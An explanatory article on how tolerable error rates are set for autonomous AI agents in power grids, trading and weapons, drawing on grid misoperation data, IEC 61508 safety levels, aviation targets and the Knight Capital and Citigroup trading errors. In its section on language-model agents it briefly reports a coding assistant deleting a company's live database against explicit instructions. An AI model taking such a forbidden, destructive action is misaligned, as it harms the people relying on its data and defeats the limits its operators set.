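# Acceptable error rates for autonomous AI agents in energy grids, financial systems and weapons

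## What counts as an error and how a tolerance is stated

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools or machines. Engineers, banks and armed forces are adopting or considering such agents for work in which a wrong action can cut off electricity, lose money or kill people. No agent is free of error, so whoever deploys one has to decide how much error to accept. A tolerance is the highest frequency of a stated harm that a rule allows or that an operator or the public accepts.

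The idea of tolerable risk is older than AI. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines it as the level of risk that society accepts in a specified context, and counts a system as safe when its risk is below that level. The same aircraft may have different tolerable risks in commercial and military service, and the Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would accept today. An acceptable error rate therefore depends on the use as well as on the machine.

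### Errors and harms

An error is a wrong action. Harm is the injury, damage to property or the environment, or financial loss that may result from it. Many errors cause no harm, and a few cause a great deal.

Power grids show the difference because their operators have counted errors for years. Protective relays detect faults on a line, such as short circuits, and disconnect ("trip") the line. Grid engineers call it a misoperation when a relay fails to act, acts too late, or acts when nothing required it. The *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) from WECC, the body that oversees reliability in the western North American grid, reports 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%, which WECC rated as favourable. In the same quarter, a large disturbance cut off transmission lines, generators and customers, and WECC's severity total was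 the highest on a chart going back to 2021. The misoperation rate did not reflect that disturbance, whatever its cause.

For this reason the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, has added a separate score for how much risk each misoperation poses. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), which covers another region of the grid, describes a 2024 case in which an earlier staff mistake kept a protection system from disconnecting a generator during a fault that could have damaged it. The case scored 0.94, while the region's goal is to bring the typical score below 0.6.

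### False positives and false negatives

An agent can err by acting when it should not (a false positive) or by failing to act when it should (a false negative), and the two errors rarely cause equal harm.

On the grid, disconnecting a healthy line is a false positive and leaving a faulty line connected is a false negative. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found in *NERC MISOPS* that needless disconnections are by far the most common misoperations. WECC regards the rarer failures to disconnect as more severe, because the fault stays on the system until more distant equipment clears it. Six of WECC's 53 misoperations were failures to disconnect or slow disconnections. Needless disconnections can still be serious, because the power has to flow through other lines. Misoperations have worsened most cascading outages, in which one failure overloads other parts of the grid and makes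 them fail too.

In payments, a false positive is a legitimate purchase that a bank or processor blocks. Stripe's guide for merchants, *Payment fraud detection*, gives an illustration in which 0.1% of transactions are fraudulent and the system wrongly blocks 1.0% of legitimate ones. Out of a million payments, 1,000 would be fraudulent and the system would block 9,990 legitimate ones, about ten for every fraud. Even if it caught every fraud, its overall accuracy would be 99.0%, while a system that blocked nothing would be 99.9% accurate. An accuracy figure that combines the two kinds of error can therefore rank a useless filter above a working one. Declines can also drive customers away. According to Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024), people who experience more than three declines on a card are 2.5 times less likely to use it again.

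In war, attacking a civilian mistaken for a combatant is a false positive. A false negative may also kill, for example when a defensive system does not fire at an incoming missile. Military policy uses the wider term "unintended engagement" for force used against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US directive on the subject, aims to minimise the "probability and consequences" of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The 2012 version, which FAS's *Weapons Autonomy* summarises, included jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. An enemy can therefore raise a weapon's error rate on purpose, much as fraudsters do with banks' systems, and a rate measured on a quiet test range may not hold in battle.

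### The units of an error rate

Regulators and operators write limits in three units.

- Per action: the share of actions that are wrong. The misoperation rate of 4.3% is an example.
- Per hour of operation: the number of failures in each hour that the system runs. The US aviation regulator's target, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite as a model for AI agents, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.
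- Per year for the whole system: how often the harm occurs anywhere, from any cause. Grid planners work to a criterion of one day in ten years on which generation falls short of demand, and Moura and Hegerle (2026), in *Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, present the risks to North American supply on that basis.

Multiplying the error rate per action by the number of actions in a period gives the number of errors in that period. An agent that is 99.9% accurate gets one action in 1,000 wrong, so at a million actions a day it makes 1,000 errors a day.

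| Actions per day | Errors per hour | Errors per day | Errors per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00004 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 1 | 365 |
| 1,000,000 | 42 | 1,000 | 365,000 |

Accuracy is 99.9% in every row, but an operator who sees one error in nearly three years is unlikely to agree with one who sees 42 an hour on whether that is good enough.

Converting a yearly limit back into a limit per action requires one more number, the share of errors that cause the harm in question. Suppose a rule allows one serious outage in ten years and the agent takes a million actions a day, or 3.65 billion in the ten years. The limit would be one error in 3.65 billion actions if every error caused an outage, but one in 365,000 if only one error in 10,000 did. Safeguards that reduce the share of errors that cause harm can raise the agent's allowed error rate by the same factor.

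A low error rate can accompany a large number of errors. In ReliabilityFirst's region, protection on 138-kilovolt lines had misoperation rates between 4.4% and 9.7% from 2020 to 2024. These rates were among the lowest of any voltage class, but this class had the most misoperations because it has so many lines. On 500- and 765-kilovolt lines, the rates ranged from about 12% to about 30%. ReliabilityFirst's staff focused on the 138-kilovolt lines and did not consider the higher rates a large concern because they came from few events.

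A system's record can be fairly compared with a limit only if both use the same unit and count the same harm. The National Academies committee contrasts an error rate of 5%, which researchers consider excellent on the image-recognition test ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers can reach for critical subsystems under existing standards. The committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. But the 5% is a share of images, while safety standards usually state failures per hour for continuously running equipment. At that rate, a camera system that classified ten images a second would make 1,800 errors an hour, so the gap is larger than the two figures suggest. Counting only the errors that cause accidents would narrow it, because most misread images would cause none.

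### Expected harm and where it falls short

Severity is how much harm one error does, including whether anyone can undo it. The simplest way to combine it with frequency is to multiply:

expected harm = error rate per action × number of actions × average severity of an error

If each of the 1,000 daily errors above costs $10, the expected harm is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. This figure is useful for comparing costs. An operator can lower it by making errors rarer, letting the agent do less or reducing the cost of each error.

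Suppose another system errs on average once in 1,000 years, at a cost of $3.65 billion. Its expected harm is also $3.65 million a year, but few people would treat the two systems as interchangeable. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to multiplying probability by damage because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred to define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage. The list yields a curve showing the probability of exceeding any given amount of damage, and the expected harm is only the average of that curve. The curve for the system with the $10 errors starts high and falls to almost nothing beyond a few million dollars a year, while the curve for the other system is low throughout but extends into the billions.

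The difference matters in practice because a firm can pay $10,000 a day out of income, whereas a loss of $3.65 billion may bankrupt it, leaving no later years over which to average the loss. A week of operation is also enough to measure the frequent errors, but the rare one has about a 99% chance of not occurring in a given decade. The "once in 1,000 years" figure must therefore come from a model or a judgement, and it could be wrong by a factor of ten without anyone noticing. Harms may also differ in kind, and Kaplan and Garrick recommend keeping loss of life and loss of property separate instead of combining them into one number.

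Where the totals are well known and the harms are separate, it is fair to object to spending extra to avoid disasters, on the grounds that a death in a small accident matters as much as a death in a large one and that the extra spending may lead to more deaths overall. The objection is weaker where one event can bring down the system on which everyone depends.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human involvement in an agent's actions can take three forms, which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes for military systems. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop (some writers prefer "off"), no person is involved between activation and effect.

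The labels also apply outside the armed forces. A control-room operator who must confirm each switching action that software recommends is in the loop. Protective relays trip before anyone could react, and a fraud model has to score a payment while the customer waits. In both cases people are out of the loop for each individual action and are involved only in choosing the settings and reviewing the results.

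Whether a human is in the loop depends on which stage of a weapon's operation is meant. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, gives the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which then flies to a set region of airspace, switches on its own radar, finds the target and calculates the interception. A human is in the loop for the launch but not for the final guidance.

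"Autonomous" is no more precise. The US definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override (a human "on the loop"). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that writers routinely confuse these categories. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a future move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

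### Older automation and language-model agents

Records from relays, guided missiles and fraud filters are poor evidence about AI agents. These systems are also automatic, and some have decades of records, but they work differently from AI agents.

Fixed automation follows rules that an engineer wrote in advance. When a relay misoperates, investigators can often trace the cause to a failed part or a wrong setting and correct it. Together, these two causes accounted for 38% of the misoperations in ReliabilityFirst's figures.

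Machine learning replaces the written rule with one that a computer derives from data. A fraud model, for instance, scores a payment from its details. Its behaviour is statistical, and the National Academies committee warns against trusting such a model on inputs unlike its training data. Still, the model does one narrow task, and its operators can count both kinds of error once they learn which payments were fraudulent.

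*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in which an agent built on a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text) works. The agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing a command or using a tool, updates its memory and starts again. Unlike traditional automation, it can put together sequences of actions that nobody specified and change its approach along the way. An early mistake can affect later steps. The possible errors also go well beyond a wrong yes-or-no answer. Replit's coding assistant, for example, deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it. Kaplan and Garrick advised risk analysts to add a category for scenarios they had not thought of, and that category is likely to be large for an agent of this kind.

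So the error records of relays or fraud filters cannot be used to judge how reliably a language-model agent will operate switches, or the reverse. But the same tolerance can apply to different systems, because a blackout does the same damage whether a relay, an agent or a person caused it.

### Four views of what is acceptable

People who set tolerances for these systems start from different ideas of what makes an error rate acceptable:

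- A ceiling derived from the harm: the worse the possible outcome, the less often it may happen.
- A limit on the loss: errors may occur at whatever rate they do, provided that controls cap what they can cost.
- Parity with people: a machine is acceptable if it errs no more than the people who would otherwise do the work.
- Human judgement at any rate: some decisions, above all those to use lethal force, require a person's judgement however seldom the machine is wrong.

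## Setting a ceiling from the size of the harm: power grids

Engineers who design chemical plants, aircraft and power systems usually start by deciding how often a given harm may happen. They then list what could cause it and require each component to fail so rarely that the combined rate stays below that ceiling. This approach is useful because the ceiling does not depend on what is easy to build. If a component would fail too often, the designers add a safeguard or leave the component out.

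### Tolerable risks of death

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain. Its 2001 publication *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* uses two limits to divide risks into three regions. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, and a risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

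Risktec, a safety consultancy, lists the limits that hazardous industries generally use:

| Risk of death to one person | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

If a plant exposed 10,000 neighbours to the highest tolerable risk, one of them would die each year on average. Limits on the risk to one person are therefore not enough for accidents that could kill many people at once. HSE also proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

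### From a ceiling to a component

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), turns this kind of ceiling into a requirement on equipment. It covers electrical and electronic systems that carry out a safety function, such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years if nothing guarded against it. A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces this to about once in 800 years, though the accident would be just as severe.

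The standard groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on failures. How that limit is measured depends on how often the function has to act. PR electronics, a manufacturer, puts the dividing line at once a year. The limit applies to the probability of failing when needed if the function acts less often than that (low demand), and to the number of dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often (high or continuous demand).

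| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours |

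HSE guidance does not allow operators to claim a failure rate lower than one failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years, for a system in high or continuous demand.

The SIL applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve. Schneider Electric, which makes such equipment, tells its customers to add up the hourly failure rates of all the parts. If three parts each fail once in 20 million hours, each part on its own is within SIL 3, but together they fail about once in 7 million hours, which is only SIL 2.

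The safety function has to catch the mistakes of the ordinary control system. Designers may not claim that the control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless they also build it to the standard. An AI agent that ran a plant would be part of the control system, so a good record alone would not entitle its owner to claim a lower failure rate.

### One in a billion flight hours

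Civil aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is the result of a similar calculation, which the European aviation regulator sets out in its guidance on aircraft systems, AMC 25.1309:

1. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe causes happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them, or one in 10 million hours. New designs should do no worse.
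3. An aircraft might have about 100 system failures that could be catastrophic. Dividing the allowance equally gives each of them one in a billion hours.

The target therefore applies to each way of failing, not to the aircraft as a whole. The guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such ways of failing and each just met the target, catastrophes would be ten times as frequent as intended. Less severe failures have higher ceilings, up to one in 100,000 hours for those that significantly reduce safety margins. The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

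### One day in ten years

Grids also combine a probability with a rule about single failures.

The probability is the planning standard of one day in ten years. To apply it, planners calculate the loss-of-load expectation, which is the expected number of days of shortfall in a year:

loss-of-load expectation = sum, over all days of the year, of the probability that available generation is below that day's peak demand

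The usual ceiling for the whole system is 0.1 days a year, but individual generators can fail far more often. Unplanned outages made conventional generators unavailable 9.2% of the time in 2025, weighted by size, according to NERC figures reported by Utility Dive. The rate had rarely exceeded 8% before.

A simplified grid shows how both figures can hold at once. Suppose it has 100 identical generators, each independently out of service 9.2% of the time, and any 80 of them can meet the peak on every day of the year. A shortfall then requires at least 21 generators to be out together. The probability of this is about 0.00027 on any day, which gives an expected 0.098 days a year and just meets the standard.

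If each generator were out of service only 8% of the time, the shortfall would happen about once in 73 years instead of once in ten. This small change in the generators' failure rate changes the system's failure rate about sevenfold. Adding a few spare generators would have a similar effect, so the failure rate planners can accept from one generator depends on how many spares there are.

Real generators also tend to fail together, for example in extreme cold, so shortfalls are more likely than calculated here. The measure also counts a brief, small shortfall the same as a day when a whole region loses power, so it sets a ceiling on how often shortfalls happen that is only loosely related to their severity.

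### Surviving the loss of any one element

Under the N-1 rule, where N is the number of elements in service, the grid must withstand the sudden loss of any one line, transformer or generator without starting a cascade. After a loss, operators must adjust flows and generation so that the grid could withstand another.

Under N-1, the harm from an AI agent's wrong action depends largely on the state of the grid at the time. If the agent disconnects a healthy line on a grid that complies with N-1, the rest of the system should absorb the loss. If another line is already out and operators have not finished adjusting, the same action may cut off power to a city.

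Suppose an agent wrongly disconnects a line 100 times a year, at random moments, and operators need half an hour each time to make the grid secure again. An error would occur within half an hour of the previous one about 0.6 times a year. With ten errors a year, this would happen about once in 175 years. Reducing the errors tenfold reduces the overlaps a hundredfold, provided the errors are independent. N-1 does not protect against a single error that disconnects several elements at once.

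### How often protective relays are wrong

Protective relays on the western grid had the 4.3% misoperation rate already mentioned. In the central region that MRO oversees, the rate was nearly 6% in 2024, the lowest in six years, according to Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*.

Roughly one protection operation in 20 is wrong, yet the system rarely suffers a major failure. WECC notes that events in the more severe categories usually occur less than once a year in its region. Relays there misoperate 53 times a quarter, or about 200 times a year. Even if misoperations had caused every severe event, fewer than one misoperation in 200 would have led to a severe event.

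It would be a mistake to conclude that an AI agent on the grid may get 5% of its actions wrong, for three reasons:

- NERC's rate, as ReliabilityFirst explains, counts only the occasions on which protection operated. A relay checks its line continuously, and the many hours in which it correctly does nothing do not count. An agent that was wrong in 5% of all its decisions would make far more errors.
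- A relay can usually disconnect only the equipment around it. An agent with access to a control centre could operate many devices across the grid.
- Planners have had decades to design backup protection and spare capacity around the ways in which relays fail. They have no such experience with agents.

It is therefore difficult to convert a system-wide limit, such as one day in ten years, into a limit per action, because the share of errors that cause harm depends on how much the grid can absorb, which varies by the hour. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC, in its 2026 reliability report, found that the North American system was still reliable but that new risks were reducing its margin for error. As that margin shrinks, an agent could do more damage from one year to the next even if its error rate stayed the same.

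### What AI does in control rooms

In 2025 and 2026, most of the AI that North American grid operators described informed people and did not operate equipment.

ERCOT runs the grid for about 90% of Texas's electricity demand. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning tools in use. One forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other forecasts the demand of large flexible customers, from two hours to a week ahead. A third, still in development, looks for anomalies in market prices. ERCOT also sees a role for language models in emergencies, when they could recommend actions such as cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. ERCOT describes these models as supportive tools under expert oversight, because their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications.

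Utilities have adopted language-model agents in planning offices sooner than in control rooms. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* describes agents that prepare data and run parts of the studies a utility needs before it connects a new power plant. According to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the agents have cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours. Conventional software still runs the physical simulations, and Duke's engineers make all the final decisions. An error at this stage may waste months, but engineers have time to find it before anyone builds anything.

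The US national laboratories are working on tools for real-time operation:

- Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing systems from AWS in its own operations centre. They combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of how electricity flows, partly to reduce the false statements that language models produce. A researcher quoted in AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* says that the aim is to augment human oversight.
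- Argonne and other laboratories have a model that analyses possible states of the grid 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026).
- The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is paying for further tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, as Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports.

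Some AI systems do more than give advice. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* mentions operators who use AI to isolate faults, and software that adjusts heating and cooling in buildings or shifts electricity use to cheaper hours. The building controls act without approval at each step, but a wrong adjustment affects only one building.

Utilities have a practical reason to keep people in charge. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that inconsistent and unauditable outputs hold back wider use of AI. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is a problem because the grid's process for handling relay errors depends on finding the cause of each one.

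It is unclear how long the present arrangement will last. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that the adoption of AI in critical infrastructure is outpacing the safeguards. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with.

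Their paper contrasts an AI failure at a bank, which might produce an unneeded fraud alert, with a control system failure at a utility, which might cut off power or water. The comparison is somewhat unfair to utilities because it sets a minor error against a severe one. A poor demand forecast is also an AI failure at a utility, and reserves usually cover it. The contrast is fairer as a description of the worst cases, which a ceiling has to limit.

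### What the rules require

NERC's reliability standards became mandatory in the United States after the blackout of 2003. Their numerical limits mostly concern the condition of the grid. For instance, if the flow on a line exceeds a limit whose breach could cause cascading outages, operators have at most 30 minutes to bring it back within the limit. The standard on relay misoperations requires owners to investigate suspected misoperations and correct the causes, but it sets no maximum rate. Another standard requires certified human operators in the positions that control the grid in real time. None of these standards sets a permitted error rate for AI.

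NERC's cybersecurity standards may affect AI more than its operating standards do. ERCOT points out that machine learning often relies on cloud computing, and that NERC may need to revise its definitions before operators can run critical systems in the cloud.

The European Union's AI Act is more direct but contains no number either. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components in critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, and the Act itself names the supply of electricity. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. In the instructions for use, providers must state the level of accuracy and how they measured it. The Act leaves the choice of an appropriate level to providers and technical standards.

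These duties do not apply yet. An amending law moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date applies whether or not the technical standards are ready. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A utility that installs an agent in 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the accuracy duty.

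Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises draft Commission guidelines under which a system would remain high-risk even if a person reviews its output, and regulators would assess linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose as one system. A utility therefore also could not avoid the duties by adding an approval button or by dividing the work among several small agents.

### Who chooses the ceiling

This approach starts from a tolerable level of risk, which engineering alone cannot determine because it depends, in IEC's words, on "the current values of society". According to Risktec, HSE first used the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced. The limit therefore reflects the risk some workers put up with, which is not necessarily the risk they should have faced. The standard of one day in ten years is also a convention, which planners have kept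 for decades while the uses of electricity have changed.

HSE was open about this. Its framework began with nuclear power stations, after a public inquiry recommended explaining the risks. HSE consulted widely before extending it to other industries and received over 150 responses, most of them favourable. People can dispute a published ceiling more easily than an operator's judgement that a system is good enough. But a published number can be misused. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that this has happened with HSE's limits, which companies widely use to set their own targets.

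### Failures that nobody listed

A more serious difficulty is that engineers can divide a ceiling only among failures they have identified. The aviation calculation works because engineers can list the catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems and check each one. Nobody has such a list for an agent that composes its own sequences of actions, so nobody knows how many failures to divide the ceiling among.

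The problem is older than machine learning. IEC distinguishes random failures, such as a part wearing out, from systematic failures, such as a mistake in the specification or the software. Engineers can measure the rate of random failures by observing many copies of a part. A systematic failure recurs on every copy whenever the same conditions recur. HSE studied 34 incidents involving control systems and traced 44% to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 6% to installation and commissioning. About two-thirds of the causes were present before the system entered service. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, but it suggests that reliable parts would not have prevented most of these failures.

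For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies on development methods instead of a measured failure rate, and these become stricter with each safety integrity level (SIL). They include precise specifications, reviews and tests against each requirement. A language model has no specification of this kind for most of what it does. The 2010 edition of the standard recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

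In many industrial plants, the protection system can make the process safe by shutting it down, so a needless shutdown costs money but endangers nobody. On a grid, a needless disconnection strains the rest of the system. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, generators disconnected one after another as the voltage rose. A limit on dangerous failures in a grid therefore has to count needless actions as well as missed ones, and a safeguard that makes one less likely may make the other more likely.

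### The engineers' reply

Engineers can reply that they only need to know which physical conditions are dangerous, and that there are far fewer of these than ways an agent might fail. A line overheats if it carries too much current, whether a storm, an operator or an AI agent is responsible, and a relay that measures the current can disconnect the line without identifying the cause. HSE's guidance follows this reasoning. It favours simple protective measures over complex ones, and recommends different technologies and physical separation so that one fault does not disable everything.

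On this view, the ceiling applies to the agent and its protection together. Suppose the ceiling for a harm is once in 1,000 years, and the agent issues a command that could cause it once every two years. The protection may then fail on at most one in 500 such commands, which is within SIL 2. If the agent issued such a command every month, the protection could fail on only one in 12,000. HSE warns that a control system that fails more often makes more demands on the protection, which raises the overall probability of an accident.

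Existing relays give an idea of what is achievable. On the western grid, disconnection failed or was slow in six of 1,223 operations, or about one in 200. That rate would correspond to SIL 2, although the counts are not a formal assessment and backup protection covers many of the failures. With a safeguard that fails once in 200 times, the agent that issued a dangerous command every two years would cause the harm once in 400 years, so it would need a second safeguard or a lower error rate of its own.

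The reply is convincing for damage to particular equipment, but less so for harm that arises from many actions, each within its limits. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a working grid and found that the whole grid's performance began to decline as they increased the number of operators who had AI. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, which the others struggled to understand and respond to. A simulation cannot establish how real operators would behave, but a relay that monitors one line would not detect this problem.

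Operators could also test how an agent's proposed action would affect the whole grid before anyone carries it out. Control centres already have software that calculates whether the grid would survive the loss of each element, and the same software could run this test. The test would not rely on the agent's reasoning, but it would need accurate data about the state of the grid. ERCOT found that wrong input data caused most of the pricing anomalies in its market, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. If the agent and the test both used the same wrong data, the test could approve the agent's mistake.

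## Limiting the loss instead of the error rate: financial systems

Banks and trading firms make mistakes every day, and regulators do not expect this to stop. Much of financial regulation concerns how far a mistake can spread before someone stops or reverses it. On this view, a firm can accept an agent that makes frequent errors if each one loses little money, but should refuse an agent that rarely errs if a single error could bankrupt the firm.

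A limit on the loss also implies a limit on the number of errors:

permitted errors per year = acceptable loss per year ÷ largest possible loss from one error

A firm that can afford to lose $1 million a year can tolerate 1,000 errors if none can cost more than $1,000, but only ten if each could cost $100,000. Reducing the largest possible loss by a factor of 100 therefore protects the firm as much as making the agent 100 times more accurate. Limiting the loss is also often easier, because a firm can cap the size of a payment without knowing why the agent might get it wrong.

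### Why finance can tolerate errors

Most financial errors cause losses that can be measured in money. A bank can refund a customer it has wrongly charged, an exchange can cancel an obviously mistaken trade, and an insurer can cover some of the remaining loss. A lender expects some borrowers not to repay, so it charges all of them a little more interest. A grid operator has no equivalent, because nobody can undo a blackout after it has happened.

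In guidance issued in 2011, US bank regulators similarly told banks that skilled modelling and thorough validation could not eliminate the risk of a statistical model being wrong. They recommended further precautions, including limits on how a bank uses a model.

### Blocking orders before they reach the market

The cheapest time to stop a mistaken trade is before it happens. The US market access rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject:

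- orders that would take a customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders outside an appropriate range of price or size, either singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must keep these financial limits under its direct and exclusive control and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The rule sets no maximum error rate. It covers a broker's orders whether a person, a fixed algorithm or an AI agent produces them.

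The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, which UK law has kept, are more detailed. Under *General organisational requirements*, a firm must set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm, including on the value and number of its orders and the positions it may build up. The firm must also count how often a strategy repeats, and after a set number of repetitions the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

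### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning, about a year after it first had to comply with the market access rule.

1. Knight's order router divided each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest the old function, which now had nothing to make it stop.
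2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal for switching on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
3. On 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the signal started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to those servers.

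As a share of Knight's business, 212 faulty orders would have been a very low error rate. The loss was large because it grew by about $10 million a minute and nothing stopped it automatically. The SEC identified several missing controls:

- Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop trading.
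- No capital limit for the whole firm could block orders automatically. Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

An automatic limit on Knight's total positions would have helped, but a limit on the size of each order would not, because the trades averaged only about 100 shares. If Knight's positions grew evenly, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, so a working $2 million limit would have stopped the router within a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions. At the same percentage, the loss on $2 million would have been $140,000.

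Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. It fixed that problem but did not consider whether it could block mistaken orders from other causes. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 incident, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A person can make a similar error. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but typed the figure into the field for the number of units. The result was an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, traces what happened to it:

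1. Limits in the order-entry system that the trader could not override stopped $248 billion.
2. The trading system blocked about $7 billion more and passed the remaining $189 billion to an algorithm designed to spread the sales over the day.
3. Further controls suspended orders worth $163 billion while the algorithm was selling.
4. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the rest.

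| | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Old code left on one server | Figure typed in the wrong field |
| Intended trades | 212 small customer orders | Sale of $58 million |
| Unwanted trades | Positions of $6.65 billion | Sales of $1.4 billion |
| Duration | About 45 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Loss | Over $460 million | $48 million |
| Average loss per minute | About $10 million | About $3.4 million |

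Citigroup's mistaken order was far larger than Knight's unwanted positions, but it cost about a tenth as much. The bank's limits stopped about 94% of the order, and the algorithm traded slowly enough for the trader to cancel most of the rest.

Even so, the limits had serious gaps. The London desk had no firm limit on the total value of an order, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The limit for each company's shares was $2 billion, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million. The trader saw a warning that listed 711 messages, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. One monitoring system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, which was more than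 the error had cost.

A hard limit on total value would have prevented most or all of the loss in both cases, even though one error came from software and the other from a person. This is a good reason to apply the same limits to AI agents, whose errors are harder to predict than either kind.

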